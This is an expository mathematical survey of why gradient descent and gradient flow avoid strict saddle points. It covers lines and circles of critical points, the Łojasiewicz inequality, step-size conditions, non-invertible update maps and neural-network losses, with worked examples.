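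In ℝᵈ, finitely many balls may not be enough to cover even a bounded set of strict saddles. For example, the critical points of xy² form the x-axis. The points (c, 0) with c < 0 are maxima with a negative eigenvalue, and those with c > 0 are minima. A ball around (c, 0) with c < 0 and radius greater than |c| would contain some of the minima. Every gradient-flow trajectory that starts close enough to one of those minima stays close to it, and so would stay in the ball forever. These starting points have positive area, but by the centre-stable manifold theorem, the points whose trajectories stay in the ball forever must form a null set. The radius in the theorem can therefore be at most |c|, and may be smaller. If it is |c|/2 for every c, any finite selection of the balls misses the maxima close enough to the origin, but a countable selection can cover all the maxima.

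The same thing can happen on the lines of critical points that duplicated neurons create, where a stretch of strict saddles can border a stretch of minima.

### Why the argument does not apply to minima

If the covering argument worked for every critical point, it would prove that gradient descent almost never converges. This is false for y²/2, and we can check which step of the argument fails there.

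At a point (c, 0), the derivative of g has eigenvalues 1 and 1 − α, so there is a centre direction and a stable direction but no unstable one. The centre-stable manifold therefore has the full dimension 2 and contains a neighbourhood of the point. Lindelöf's lemma still gives a countable cover, and every trajectory that converges to the axis still ends up in one of these manifolds. But the manifolds now have positive area, so the union P need not be null, and for this function it is the whole plane.

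Changing the sign to −y²/2 keeps the same critical points but makes them maxima, with eigenvalues 0 and −1. One step now sends (x, y) to (x, (1 + α)y). The centre-stable manifold at each critical point is a piece of the x-axis. Countably many of these pieces cover the axis, and their union has zero area. Gradient descent converges to a critical point only if it starts at one.

Each selected ball must therefore be centred at a point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Panageas and Piliouras use balls around all critical points, which is slightly too broad, because the selection could then include balls centred at minima. In their joint 2017 paper, Lee, Panageas, Piliouras and colleagues use balls only around fixed points where the map's derivative has an eigenvalue of absolute value above 1. For gradient descent, these points include every strict saddle.

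The covering argument fails at non-strict saddles, as it does at minima, because neither has an unstable direction. If a line of critical points contains both strict and non-strict saddles, the theorem covers only the strict ones. Even a single non-strict saddle can attract a positive-measure set of starting points, as in x² + y³. If a duplication line has only two non-strict points, the theorem still does not bound how many starting points converge to them.

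### A line of saddles in three dimensions

Panageas and Piliouras illustrate their theorem with the function

f(x, y, z) = 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z.

Its gradient is (2y + 2z − 2, 2x − 1, 2x − 1). This is zero exactly when x = 1/2 and y + z = 1, so the critical points form the line (1/2, w, 1 − w), where w is any real number. The Hessian is the same everywhere:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 |
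| y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 2 | 0 | 0 |

It has the following eigenvalues and eigenvectors:

- 0, with eigenvector (0, 1, −1), which points along the critical line;
- 2√2, with eigenvector (√2, 1, 1);
- −2√2, with eigenvector (−√2, 1, 1).

Every point of the line is therefore a strict saddle. The largest curvature is L = 2√2, so the theorem applies to step sizes below 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354.

We can find the stable set exactly. Measure the position relative to the critical line by

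u = x − 1/2 and s = (y + z − 1)/√2,

which are both zero on the line. The gradient is then (2√2 s, 2u, 2u), and one step of gradient descent gives

u(k+1) = u(k) − 2√2 α s(k),
s(k+1) = s(k) − 2√2 α u(k).

Adding and subtracting these equations separates them:

u(k+1) + s(k+1) = (1 − 2√2 α)(u(k) + s(k)),
u(k+1) − s(k+1) = (1 + 2√2 α)(u(k) − s(k)).

The difference y − z never changes, because the second and third components of the gradient are equal. The sum u + s shrinks to zero and the difference u − s grows by a fixed factor at every step, unless it is zero from the start. So gradient descent converges if and only if u = s at the start, which is the plane

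x − 1/2 = (y + z − 1)/√2.

This plane is the stable set of the whole line of saddles, and it has zero volume. Within the plane, each saddle attracts only the points on a single line. Since y − z stays constant, gradient descent started at a point (x, y, z) in the plane converges to the saddle with w = (1 + y − z)/2.

With α = 0.1, the sum shrinks by a factor of about 0.717 per step and the difference grows by a factor of about 1.283. If the difference starts at 10⁻⁶, it reaches 1 after about 56 steps. In the new coordinates f = ((u + s)² − (u − s)²)/√2 − 1, so f tends to −∞ along every trajectory that starts outside the plane. These trajectories avoid the saddles but don't reach a minimum, because f has none.

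In this example, g is an affine map, so the centre-stable manifold theorem works with balls of any radius. Balls of radius 1 around the saddles with integer w cover the line, since neighbouring centres are √2 apart. Each ball meets the plane in a disc, which serves as its surface Wᵢ.

The saddle with w = 0.3 is about 0.42 from the centre of the ball around w = 0, so a trajectory that converges to this saddle eventually stays in that ball and ends up on the disc for w = 0. Going back one step stretches each disc away from the critical line by a factor of 1/0.717 ≈ 1.39 and leaves its extent along the line unchanged. Over all steps back, each disc sweeps out an infinite strip of width 2. The strips overlap and fill the plane, so in this case P is exactly the stable set.

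### Gradient flow and other methods

The covering argument works for any continuously differentiable map whose derivative is invertible everywhere, not just for gradient descent. The 2017 paper proves this and applies it to block coordinate descent, mirror descent and the proximal point method. The proximal point method chooses the next point by minimising f(z) + ‖z − x(k)‖²/(2α) over z. With α < 1/L, the derivative of its update map at a critical point has an eigenvalue 1/(1 + αλ) for each Hessian eigenvalue λ. This is above 1 exactly when λ is negative, so strict saddles are unstable for this method too. Muşat and Boumal use the same countable cover for methods whose update map changes from step to step.

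For gradient flow, Achour and colleagues apply the argument to the map that sends each starting point to its position after one unit of time. They do not assume that solutions exist for all time, so this map may be undefined at some points. But its domain is open and it has a smooth inverse on its image, so preimages of null sets are null.

This requires no bound on the curvature, so the flow version covers the two circles of saddles in the previous section's matrix-factorisation example, even though that loss has degree four and no global L. The result agrees with the direct calculation there.

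### Trajectories that do not converge to a single point

The theorem concerns only trajectories that converge to a strict saddle. For an isolated critical point this is a mild restriction, but near a continuum there are several ways to approach. Achour and colleagues distinguish three sets of starting points for a set C of critical points:

- the strong stable set, from which the trajectory converges to one point of C;
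- the stable set, from which the distance between the trajectory and C tends to zero;
- the weak stable set, from which the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to C.

Each set contains the one before it, and all three are equal if C is a single isolated critical point. The covering argument shows only that the strong stable set has measure zero. It does not cover, for example, a trajectory that approaches a closed curve of saddles while circling along it forever. Such a trajectory would pass from one ball to the next without staying in any, so it need not lie in any surface Wᵢ.

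Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, faced this difficulty in a model of evolution. They treat two genes as players in a game with the same payoff for both, and the variants of each gene as its strategies. They show that, from almost every starting point, each gene ends up with a single variant if no row or column of the payoff matrix contains the same number twice.

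Even then the game can have uncountably many equilibria. In one of their examples, the first player has three strategies and the second has two, with payoffs (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2, 3). If the second player chooses each strategy half the time, all three of the first player's strategies earn 2.5. The second player is also indifferent if the first plays the three strategies with probabilities 1/2 − 2t/3, 1/2 − t/3 and t, for any t between 0 and 3/4. These equilibria form a line segment.

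Standard results for such games show only that the distance to the set of equilibria tends to zero, so a trajectory could still move in and out of the same neighbourhood infinitely often. Mehta and colleagues therefore prove that every trajectory converges to a single point before applying Lindelöf's lemma.

Panageas and Piliouras instead assume that every trajectory has a limit, and conclude that gradient descent converges to a local minimum with probability one if all saddles are strict.

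## Whether a trajectory near a continuum of saddles settles at a point

Every bounded trajectory converges to a point if the function is real-analytic, but for some functions that are smooth and not analytic, a trajectory may have no limit. It then matters which of the three stable sets of Achour and colleagues a theorem covers. For a set C of critical points, the strong stable set contains the starting points whose trajectories converge to a point of C. The ordinary stable set contains those whose trajectories' distance from C tends to zero, and the weak stable set contains those whose trajectories come arbitrarily close to C.

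### Why the three sets agree at an isolated critical point

A limit point of a trajectory is a point that the trajectory approaches along some sequence of times tending to infinity. The proof in EPFL's *Global Dynamics of Gradient Systems* (2022) first shows that every limit point q is critical. Along the trajectory, f decreases towards f(q). If the gradient at q were not zero, gradient flow from any point close enough to q would lower f by at least some fixed amount within a short time. The trajectory passes through such points at arbitrarily late times, so f would eventually fall below f(q), which is a contradiction.

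Let p be an isolated critical point, and take a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to it. Unless the trajectory starts at p, it never reaches p in finite time, so p is a limit point. If the trajectory did not converge to p, it would cross some small sphere around p infinitely often. The sphere is compact, so the crossings would accumulate at a point on it, and that point would be critical. This is impossible if the sphere is small enough, because p is isolated. The weak and strong stable sets of p are therefore equal.

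Gradient descent moves in discrete steps, so it might skip over a sphere around p. But with α < 1/L, a single step at most doubles the distance to p, so each time the sequence leaves the ball of radius ε around p, it lands at a distance between ε and 2ε from p. The same argument works with this shell in place of the sphere.

The argument fails in a continuum because q can be another of its points. Malvetti, Arenz and colleagues (2024) recall in *Randomized Gradient Descents on Riemannian Manifolds* that if the set {x : f(x) ≤ c} is compact for every c, the limit points of each trajectory still form a non-empty, compact and connected set of critical points. That set could be a single point or a whole circle.

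### The Mexican hat

Curry described a function with a circle of limit points in 1944. It is zero on the unit circle and positive elsewhere, and a gully outside the circle spirals inwards with infinitely many turns. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, give an explicit formula for a similar function, with the spiral inside the circle. In polar coordinates (r, θ), their "Mexican hat" is zero for r ≥ 1, and for r < 1 it is

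f = e⁻ᵘ [1 − A sin(θ − u)], where u = 1/(1 − r²) and A = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴).

All derivatives exist and vanish at r = 1. (At the centre of the disc the formula has only three continuous derivatives, but this does not affect the behaviour near the circle.)

The factor A makes the curve θ = u a trajectory of gradient flow. As r tends to 1, u tends to infinity, so the trajectory winds around the disc infinitely many times and has every point of the unit circle as a limit point. The sine is zero on this curve, so f = e^(−θ). Near the circle, the length of the gradient is also about e^(−θ), so θ grows roughly like ln t, and each further turn multiplies the elapsed time by about e^(2π) ≈ 535.

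Gradient flow spirals forever in this way from almost every point of the open disc. Trajectories cannot cross, so any other trajectory that approaches the circle from inside must stay between successive turns of the first one and wind around with it. A trajectory that does not approach the circle must converge to a critical point inside the disc. There are finitely many of these, and each has a direction of negative curvature, so together they attract only a set of measure zero.

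These spiralling trajectories also show that the three stable sets can differ. If C is a single point of the circle, a spiralling trajectory belongs to the weak stable set of C but not to its stable set. If C is the whole circle, the trajectory belongs to the stable set but not to the strong stable set.

The circle consists of minima, but adding a third coordinate turns its points into saddles:

- For f(x, y) − z², the points of the circle at z = 0 are strict saddles. The z-coordinate grows like e²ᵗ unless it starts at zero, so only a null set of starting points approaches the circle.
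- For f(x, y) + z³, they are non-strict saddles. The z-coordinate tends to zero from every z ≥ 0, so almost every start with r < 1 and z ≥ 0 approaches the circle without converging. The strong stable set of the circle is just the surface r = 1, z ≥ 0, which has zero volume.

In the second case, the circle would count as avoided under a theorem about the strong stable set alone, even though gradient flow approaches it from a set of starting points with infinite volume.

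*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) adapts the Mexican hat function to a smooth model with parameters θ ∈ ℝ³ and an exponential loss. The model is homogeneous, meaning that scaling θ by a factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Under gradient flow from suitable starting points, the direction θ/‖θ‖ does not converge, and its limit points form a circle.

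### The Łojasiewicz inequality

A function is real-analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point. Łojasiewicz proved that every critical point p of such a function has a neighbourhood U, a constant c > 0 and an exponent μ < 1 such that

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c |f(x) − f(p)|^μ for all x in U.

The inequality means that the gradient can be small only where f is very close to f(p). For xⁿ in one variable, with n ≥ 2, it holds with μ = 1 − 1/n, so flatter functions need exponents closer to 1. For y² − x² on ℝ³, μ = 1/2 works at every point of the line of saddles. On the spiral of the Mexican hat, the gradient is about as large as f, so the inequality would need μ = 1, which is just outside the permitted range.

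The inequality limits how far a trajectory can travel. Suppose that a gradient-flow trajectory has a limit point p, as every bounded trajectory does, and let h(t) = f(x(t)) − f(p). If h reaches zero, the trajectory has stopped. Otherwise h stays positive, and since the speed ‖x'‖ equals ‖∇f‖, we have h' = −‖∇f‖ ‖x'‖. While the trajectory is in U,

d/dt h^(1−μ) = (1 − μ) h^(−μ) h' ≤ −c(1 − μ) ‖x'‖.

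Integrating from time t₁ onwards bounds the distance travelled inside U:

length ≤ h(t₁)^(1−μ) / (c(1 − μ)).

We still need to show that the trajectory does not leave U. Take a ball of radius ρ around p inside U. Because p is a limit point and h tends to zero, there is a time t₁ when the trajectory is within ρ/2 of p and the length bound is below ρ/2. From then on, the trajectory cannot travel far enough to leave the ball, so its total length is finite. Since ρ can be arbitrarily small, the trajectory converges to p.

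The argument works at saddles as well as at minima, whether or not they are isolated, and it puts no condition on the Hessian. For μ > 1/2, it also bounds the distance to p by a constant times t^(−(1−μ)/(2μ−1)). For z³, where μ = 2/3, this bound decays as 1/t, as does the exact solution z(t) = z(0)/(1 + 3z(0)t) for a positive start.

### The discrete version

Absil and colleagues extend the argument to sequences x(0), x(1), … that satisfy two conditions. For some σ > 0 and all large enough k,

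f(x(k)) − f(x(k+1)) ≥ σ ‖∇f(x(k))‖ ‖x(k+1) − x(k)‖,

and if f(x(k+1)) = f(x(k)), then x(k+1) = x(k). The first condition requires each step to lower f in proportion to its length and to the size of the gradient. The second prevents the sequence from wandering through critical points at no cost.

Suppose that f is analytic and the sequence has a limit point p. With h(k) = f(x(k)) − f(p), the Łojasiewicz inequality gives

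‖x(k+1) − x(k)‖ ≤ [h(k) − h(k+1)] / (σc h(k)^μ) ≤ [h(k)^(1−μ) − h(k+1)^(1−μ)] / (σc(1 − μ)).

Adding these bounds over k cancels all but the first and last terms, so the total length is finite. Such a sequence therefore either converges to one point or goes to infinity.

Gradient descent with a constant step size α < 1/L satisfies both conditions. Because the gradient is L-Lipschitz, each step decreases f by at least α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(x(k))‖², so the first condition holds with σ = 1 − αL/2. Together with the theorem of Panageas and Piliouras, this means that gradient descent almost surely converges to a local minimum if f is analytic with an L-Lipschitz gradient, its trajectories are bounded, and every critical point other than a local minimum has a negative Hessian eigenvalue.

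Neither analyticity nor the descent condition is enough alone. Absil and colleagues place points on the spiral of the Mexican hat at equal angles ω, where ω/π is irrational. This sequence satisfies both descent conditions, with σ = (1 − e^(−ω))/4, but its limit points fill the circle. For the opposite case they use

f(x, y, z) = (√(x² + y²) − 1)² + z²,

which is analytic near its circle of minima. A trust-region method chooses each step by approximately minimising a quadratic model of f within a limited radius. If the model is flat in the direction around the circle, the method can add sideways movement to each step at no cost. It can then circle forever while still meeting the usual requirement on how much each step lowers the model.

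### Functions for which every bounded trajectory converges

The loss of a tanh network with squared error is analytic, because it is a composition of analytic functions. Matrix factorisation and deep linear networks have polynomial losses, which are also analytic. ReLU losses are not analytic, so this form of the theorem does not cover them.

Morse–Bott functions need not be analytic, but they satisfy the inequality with μ = 1/2. In the coordinates of the Morse–Bott lemma, f − f(C) = |y₊|² − |y₋|², which is at most the squared distance from C, and the norm of the gradient is at least a constant multiple of that distance. Malvetti and colleagues therefore state that if {x : f(x) ≤ c} is also compact for every c, every gradient-flow trajectory converges to a single critical point, and almost every one converges to a local minimum.

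*Gradient Flow in Morse and Analytic Settings* (Zhang, 2023) bounds how far a trajectory near a manifold of minima drifts along it. If the trajectory converges to a point p, the component of its displacement from p parallel to the manifold is at most a constant times the square of the perpendicular component. At a perpendicular distance of 0.01, the remaining drift is therefore at most on the order of 0.0001.

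For many neural-network losses, the sets {x : f(x) ≤ c} are unbounded, because rescaling orbits and duplication lines extend to infinity at constant loss. If the loss is analytic, bounded trajectories still converge, but other trajectories might escape to infinity. Adding a penalty proportional to ‖x‖² to a non-negative loss rules this out.

### From the strong to the weak stable set

Let C be a compact connected component of the critical set, meaning a bounded connected set of critical points that is not part of any larger one. Achour and colleagues show that if f is analytic, every trajectory in the weak stable set of C converges to a point of C.

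1. The trajectory comes arbitrarily close to C. Unless it starts in C, it does so only at later and later times. Since C is compact, the trajectory has a limit point in C.
2. The connected piece of the limit set that contains this point consists of critical points and meets C, so it lies inside C and is bounded. Achour and colleagues prove that if a limit set has more than one piece, all its pieces are unbounded. This limit set therefore has only one piece, and that piece lies in C.
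3. The trajectory is therefore bounded, and its distance from C tends to zero. Because f is analytic, it converges to a point of C.

The first two steps do not use analyticity, so the weak and ordinary stable sets of a compact component are equal for every smooth f. If f is analytic, the strong stable set equals them too. If C consists of strict saddles, the covering argument then shows that all three sets are null. Achour and colleagues prove the same for a class of weakly strict saddles, which includes many non-strict ones.

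On ℝᵈ the length bound gives a shorter proof. Applied at the limit point from step 1, it shows that the trajectory converges to that point. Step 2 is then unnecessary, and C can be any compact set of critical points of an analytic function.

### Avoidance without a limit

When f is not analytic, we can sometimes still show that the drifting trajectories form a null set. Covering the saddles with small balls does not account for these trajectories, so we instead use one centre-stable manifold for the whole set of saddles.

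In *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2020) consider what they call a strict saddle manifold. *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2023) restates the definition as a smooth connected component S of the critical set where every point is a strict saddle and the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues stay at least a fixed distance from zero. Some neighbourhood of S then contains a surface M that contains S and leaves out the unstable directions, so M has measure zero.

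If S is compact, the argument for a single saddle still works. While a trajectory stays near S, any nonzero gap between it and M, measured along the unstable directions, grows exponentially. A trajectory that stays near S forever must therefore lie on M, even if it never settles at a point. Taking preimages under the time-one map of the flow, as in the covering proof, then shows that the stable set of S has measure zero.

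If the only zero eigenvalues belong to directions tangent to S, as in the Morse–Bott case, every trajectory that approaches S also converges to a single point. If there are additional zero eigenvalues, a trajectory may approach S but keep drifting along it. In the example f(x, y) − z², the circle lies in a larger flat region of critical points, but the plane z = 0 serves as M and contains every spiral that approaches the circle.

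The eigenvalue condition excludes duplication lines that pass through γ = 0 or γ = 1, where some eigenvalues reach zero. The requirement that S be smooth is less essential. Chow, Liu and Yi (2000), in *Center manifolds for smooth invariant manifolds*, construct a centre manifold around a smooth invariant manifold, but Bonatti and Crovisier (2014), in *Center manifolds for partially hyperbolic set without strong unstable connections*, treat compact invariant sets that need not be smooth. Their result requires a uniform separation between strongly contracting, central and strongly expanding directions, and that no strong stable or strong unstable manifold of a point in the set meets the set again. A set of critical points always satisfies this second condition, because every other point on such a manifold moves towards the critical point in forward or backward time and so cannot itself be critical.

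## Centre-stable theorems with weaker assumptions

The theorem of Panageas and Piliouras assumes that f is twice continuously differentiable, that its gradient has a global Lipschitz constant L, and that the step size is fixed and below 1/L. Neural-network losses rarely meet these conditions. Later proofs do not need the global constant, the bound on the step size or the invertibility of the update map. They also allow kinks in f, but if f has only one continuous derivative near a saddle, gradient descent can converge to that saddle from a set of positive measure.

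### Forward-invariant regions

A region S is forward-invariant if gradient descent started in S never leaves it. If S is also open and convex, the theorem of Panageas and Piliouras requires the curvature bound L only inside S, and shows that the points of S that lead to a strict saddle form a null set. The proof restricts the covering argument to S. It uses convexity to show that the gradient-descent map g is one-to-one. This step relies on a Lipschitz bound on the gradient, which comes from integrating the Hessian along the line segment between two points, so the segment must lie in S.

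Their example is the double well f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 from the background section. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3y² − 1, so L = 11 is enough on the rectangle S = (−1, 1) × (−2, 2). With α = 1/12, one step sends

(x, y) to (11x/12, (13y − y³)/12).

The x-coordinate shrinks. On S, the new y-coordinate increases with y, because its derivative (13 − 3y²)/12 is at least 1/12. Its values lie between −3/2 and 3/2, so g maps S into itself and the theorem applies.

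We can also find the stable set directly. A step increases y when 0 < y < 1 and decreases it when 1 < y < 2, and y never crosses 1 because the map is increasing and leaves 1 fixed. So every start in S with y > 0 converges to the minimum (0, 1), and by symmetry every start in S with y < 0 converges to (0, −1). Within S, only the segment y = 0 converges to the saddle at the origin. Other lines outside S also lead to the saddle, and the nearest are y = ±√13 for this step size.

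The same calculation works for the rectangle |x| < 1, |y| < R with any R > 1, provided α < 1/(3R² − 1). We can therefore cover any bounded set of starting points, but the permitted step size shrinks as the rectangle grows. For R = 10, α must be below 1/299, and no single step size covers the whole plane in this way.

### Steps up to 2/L

On a strictly convex quadratic, gradient descent converges for every step size below 2/L, so the bound 1/L in the saddle theorems looks too strict. Schaeffer and McCalla (2019), in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, raise it to 2/L, provided that the points where the Hessian has 1/α as an eigenvalue form a null set and include no saddle. At these points the derivative Dg = I − α∇²f is singular. There are no such points if α < 1/L.

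To show that some such condition is necessary, they construct the function

f(x, y) = y²/4 − q(y)x²,

where q is smooth, equals 1 for y ≤ 10 and equals −1 for y ≥ 30. Its only critical point is the origin, a strict saddle with Hessian eigenvalues −2 and 1/2. For y ≥ 30, the curvature in the x-direction is 2. With α = 1/2, one step from any such point (x, y) leads to (0, 3y/4). The trajectory then stays on the y-axis and loses a quarter of its height at each step, so it converges to the saddle. Gradient descent therefore reaches the saddle from the entire half-plane y ≥ 30.

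In a narrow strip around the y-axis, L equals 2, so the step is exactly 1/L there. The map g is invertible at the saddle, where its derivative has eigenvalues 2 and 3/4. The failure comes entirely from the distant region that g flattens onto a line.

Strong negative curvature cannot make Dg singular, because only a positive eigenvalue can equal 1/α. Schaeffer and McCalla therefore replace L with L₊, the largest positive curvature. If α < 1/L₊, then Dg is positive definite everywhere, so g is one-to-one on a convex region and the usual proof works. For y²/2 − 50x², L is 100 but L₊ is 1, so the step-size limit rises from 0.01 to 1.

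The extra condition remains for step sizes above 1/L₊, and it is hard to check for a realistic loss. Musat and Boumal show that the part of this condition about saddles is unnecessary and that the rest holds for almost every step size.

### Maps that are not invertible

The covering argument uses invertibility in two places. First, Shub's version of the centre-stable manifold theorem requires g to be invertible near the saddle. Second, going back from the manifold W to the starting point requires preimages of null sets to be null.

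The first requirement comes from the method of proof and can be dropped. Musat and Boumal use a version of the theorem that Hirsch, Pugh and Shub published in 1977, which does not require the map to be invertible anywhere. It still gives a neighbourhood B of the fixed point and a null set W that contains every trajectory staying in B forever, provided the map is continuously differentiable and its derivative at the fixed point has an eigenvalue of absolute value above 1.

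Cheridito and colleagues prove a variant of this theorem by a method that makes the reason visible. Put the fixed point at the origin and split each point into a centre-stable part u and an unstable part v. One step of the map is

u(k+1) = Bu(k) + p(x(k)),
v(k+1) = Cv(k) + q(x(k)),

where C stretches every vector by a factor of at least μ > 1, and the corrections p and q vary very little near the origin. Solving the second equation backwards gives

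v(0) = C⁻ᵏv(k) − Σ C⁻ⁱq(x(i−1)), summed over i = 1, …, k.

If the trajectory stays near the origin forever, then v(k) is bounded and the first term on the right tends to zero. So v(0) equals an infinite sum that depends only on the trajectory. Because p and q vary so little, a contraction argument shows that this equation and the first one determine the whole trajectory once u(0) is given. The starting point therefore lies on the graph of a Lipschitz function of u, and such a graph has measure zero. The argument inverts only C, so B may have eigenvalue zero, as it does for gradient descent when α = 1/λ for some positive Hessian eigenvalue λ at the saddle.

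Schaeffer and McCalla's example shows that some form of the second requirement is essential. A map has the Luzin N⁻¹ property if the preimage of every null set is null. Ponomarev proved in 1987 that a continuously differentiable map g has this property exactly when Dg(x) is invertible for almost every x.

- Suppose Dg is invertible outside a null set A. Around every other point, g has a continuously differentiable inverse. Countably many such neighbourhoods cover everything outside A, and in each of them the preimage of a null set is null. Adding A changes nothing.
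- Suppose instead that g has the property, and let A be the set where Dg is not invertible. By Sard's theorem, the image g(A) is null. Its preimage is then null too, and it contains A.

With these two replacements, the covering argument proves Musat and Boumal's theorem that a continuously differentiable map avoids its unstable fixed points if its derivative is invertible almost everywhere. A fixed point is unstable if the derivative there has an eigenvalue of absolute value above 1. The 2017 paper by Lee, Panageas, Piliouras and colleagues required the derivative to be invertible at every point.

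The Luzin property is sufficient but not necessary. For (x² − y²)/2 with α = 1, gradient descent sends (x, y) to (0, 2y). The preimage of the y-axis is the whole plane, so the property fails, but only starting points with y = 0 reach the saddle.

### Almost every step size

For gradient descent, the condition on Dg holds for almost every step size, whatever the function. Musat and Boumal prove this by relating the step sizes ruled out at each point to the points ruled out at each step size. For each point x, det(I − α∇²f(x)) is a polynomial in α of degree at most d, and it is not identically zero because it equals 1 at α = 0. So each x rules out at most d step sizes, the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues of ∇²f(x).

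For each fixed x, the matrix I − α∇²f(x) is singular for only finitely many values of α, which form a set of measure zero. By Fubini's theorem, the set of pairs (x, α) for which the matrix is singular is therefore null in ℝᵈ⁺¹. The theorem then also implies that, for almost every fixed α, the matrix is singular only on a null set of points x, which is what Ponomarev's criterion requires.

Gradient descent avoids the strict saddles of any twice continuously differentiable function f for almost every step size α > 0. The gradient need not beLipschitz, and f may increase along the trajectory. Cheridito and colleagues used a similar argument earlier for a class of ReLU networks.

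At most countably many step sizes are exceptional. Let A(α) be the set of points where 1/α is an eigenvalue of the Hessian. Each point belongs to at most d of these sets, so their volumes inside a ball of volume V add up to at most dV. Because this sum is finite, at most countably many of the sets can have positive volume inside the ball.

*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example of an exceptional step size. The function is θ⁴/2 − 3θ² + 8 for |θ| ≤ 2 and θ² for |θ| > 2, and it has a local maximum at 0. With step size α = 1/2, gradient descent sends every θ with |θ| > 2 to this maximum in one step. Any other step size avoids this, because 2 is the only curvature the function has on a set of positive length.

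The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a particular step size such as 0.1, whereas the older theorems cover every α below 1/L when L exists. After a small random change to α, the theorem applies with probability one.

Large steps can also make gradient descent avoid minima. A Hessian eigenvalue λ > 2/α gives Dg the eigenvalue 1 − αλ, which is below −1. A minimum with such an eigenvalue is an unstable fixed point, and gradient descent avoids it as it avoids strict saddles. In the double-well example above, both minima have an eigenvalue of 2. For almost every α > 1, gradient descent avoids both minima as well as the saddle, so almost no trajectory converges. Panageas and Piliouras illustrate this with α = 2, for which x changes sign at every step and does not converge. On the loss of a small ReLU network, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar found periodic trajectories, with longer periods appearing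 as the step size grows.

Musat and Boumal extend the counting argument to curved spaces such as spheres and the set of orthogonal matrices. Each step then uses a rule, called a retraction, for moving in a given direction while staying in the space. If the space and the retraction are real-analytic, gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every step size. Some condition on the retraction is necessary because the definition constrains it only for very short steps. Musat and Boumal construct a retraction that sends an open set of points directly to a saddle. For gradient descent along great circles on a sphere, they prove that every step size α up to 0.4/L works.

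### A line search that settles on one step size

In practice, many implementations choose the step size anew at each point. The standard method, Armijo backtracking, starts from a trial step ᾱ and multiplies it by a factor τ < 1 until

f(x) − f(x − α∇f(x)) ≥ rα‖∇f(x)‖²,

where r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The accepted step can jump when x changes slightly, so the resulting update map is discontinuous and the centre-stable manifold theorem does not apply to it.

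Musat and Boumal prove avoidance with one change to the starting step size. Each search starts from ᾱ as usual while the gradient norm is at least some threshold ε. Once the norm falls below ε, the next search starts from the last accepted step size.

1. Suppose the method converges to a strict saddle. The gradient norm eventually stays below ε, and from then on the step size can only decrease.
2. Near the saddle the gradient has some local Lipschitz constant K, and every step size up to 2(1 − r)/K passes the test. Backtracking therefore cannot reduce the step size indefinitely. Only finitely many values τⁱᾱ remain available, so the step size eventually becomes constant.
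3. From that moment the method is ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step. The current point lies in a null set, by the theorem for that step size.
4. Each earlier step used one of the countably many maps with step sizes ᾱ, τᾱ, τ²ᾱ, …. We do not know which, but we can take the union of the preimages under all of them. If every map has the Luzin N⁻¹ property, this union is null, and so is the set of starting points that we reach by repeating the argument.

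All the maps have the property for almost every ᾱ. If A is the null set of bad step sizes, ᾱ only needs to lie outside A, A/τ, A/τ² and so on, and the union of these sets is still null. So for any τ, r and ε and almost every ᾱ, the method avoids the strict saddles of every twice continuously differentiable function.

The qualifier "almost every" is again necessary. In the example of Musat and Boumal that equals (x² + y²)/2 far from the origin, the search accepts ᾱ = 1 whenever r ≤ 1/2, and the method lands on the saddle in one step. The result also fails for non-strict saddles. On x³ with ᾱ ≤ 1/3, the search accepts ᾱ at every step from any start between 0 and 1 − r, and the method converges to the saddle at 0.

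If f is also analytic, every trajectory of this method either converges to a critical point or leaves every bounded set, by the argument of Absil and colleagues in the previous section. For almost every ᾱ and almost every starting point, the Hessian at any limit has no negative eigenvalue. Whether the unmodified Armijo method avoids strict saddles remains open, because its step sizes do not seem to stabilize near a saddle.

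### The update map of a neural network

The counting argument assumes that f has a Hessian everywhere. This excludes ReLU networks, whose loss has kinks wherever some neuron switches on or off for a training example. In 2024, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved that the gradient-descent map has the Luzin N⁻¹ property for almost every step size in linear networks, which have no activation function. In 2025, they extended the result to networks with fully connected, convolutional and softmax attention layers, any piecewise analytic activation, such as sigmoid, ReLU or leaky ReLU, and any analytic loss function and training data. The extended result also applies to a step computed on only part of the data.

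The main difficulty is to show that the kinks form a null set in parameter space. Composing two functions that are each analytic almost everywhere does not guarantee this, because the inner function could send every point into the small set where the outer one is irregular. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar avoid the problem by using the layers. A layer computes σ(Wz), where z is the output of the previous layer and W contains weights that do not affect z. There are then three cases:

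- If z is not zero, Wz varies freely with W, so it hits a kink of σ only for a null set of weights.
- If z is zero on an open set of parameters, the layer's output is constant there and has no kinks.
- The boundary between these two cases is a null set, by induction over the layers.

The loss is therefore smooth outside a null set, and we can count excluded step sizes as before. We can assign the gradient any value at the kinks, since this affects only a null set.

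This supplies the part of the avoidance proof that goes back from W to the starting point, but it does not supply W. Showing that the saddles form a null set, which the paper notes is also necessary, would not complete the proof. For x² + y³, the gradient-descent map has the Luzin property for every α except 1/2, and the only saddle is a single point, yet for small α gradient descent converges to it from a set of positive measure. The proof also needs a direction of negative curvature and a map regular enough near the saddle for a centre-stable theorem. A ReLU network can have saddles on its kinks, where the usual theorem does not apply.

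### Maps that are smooth only off a null set

Cheridito and colleagues prove an avoidance theorem that tolerates some irregularity. Let U be an open set whose complement is null. Suppose that

- the map has a locally Lipschitz derivative on U;
- this derivative is invertible on an open subset of U whose complement is also null;
- at each fixed point in question, which must lie in U, the derivative is a symmetric matrix with an eigenvalue of absolute value above 1.

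Then the starting points that lead to these fixed points form a null set. Outside U, the map may even be discontinuous.

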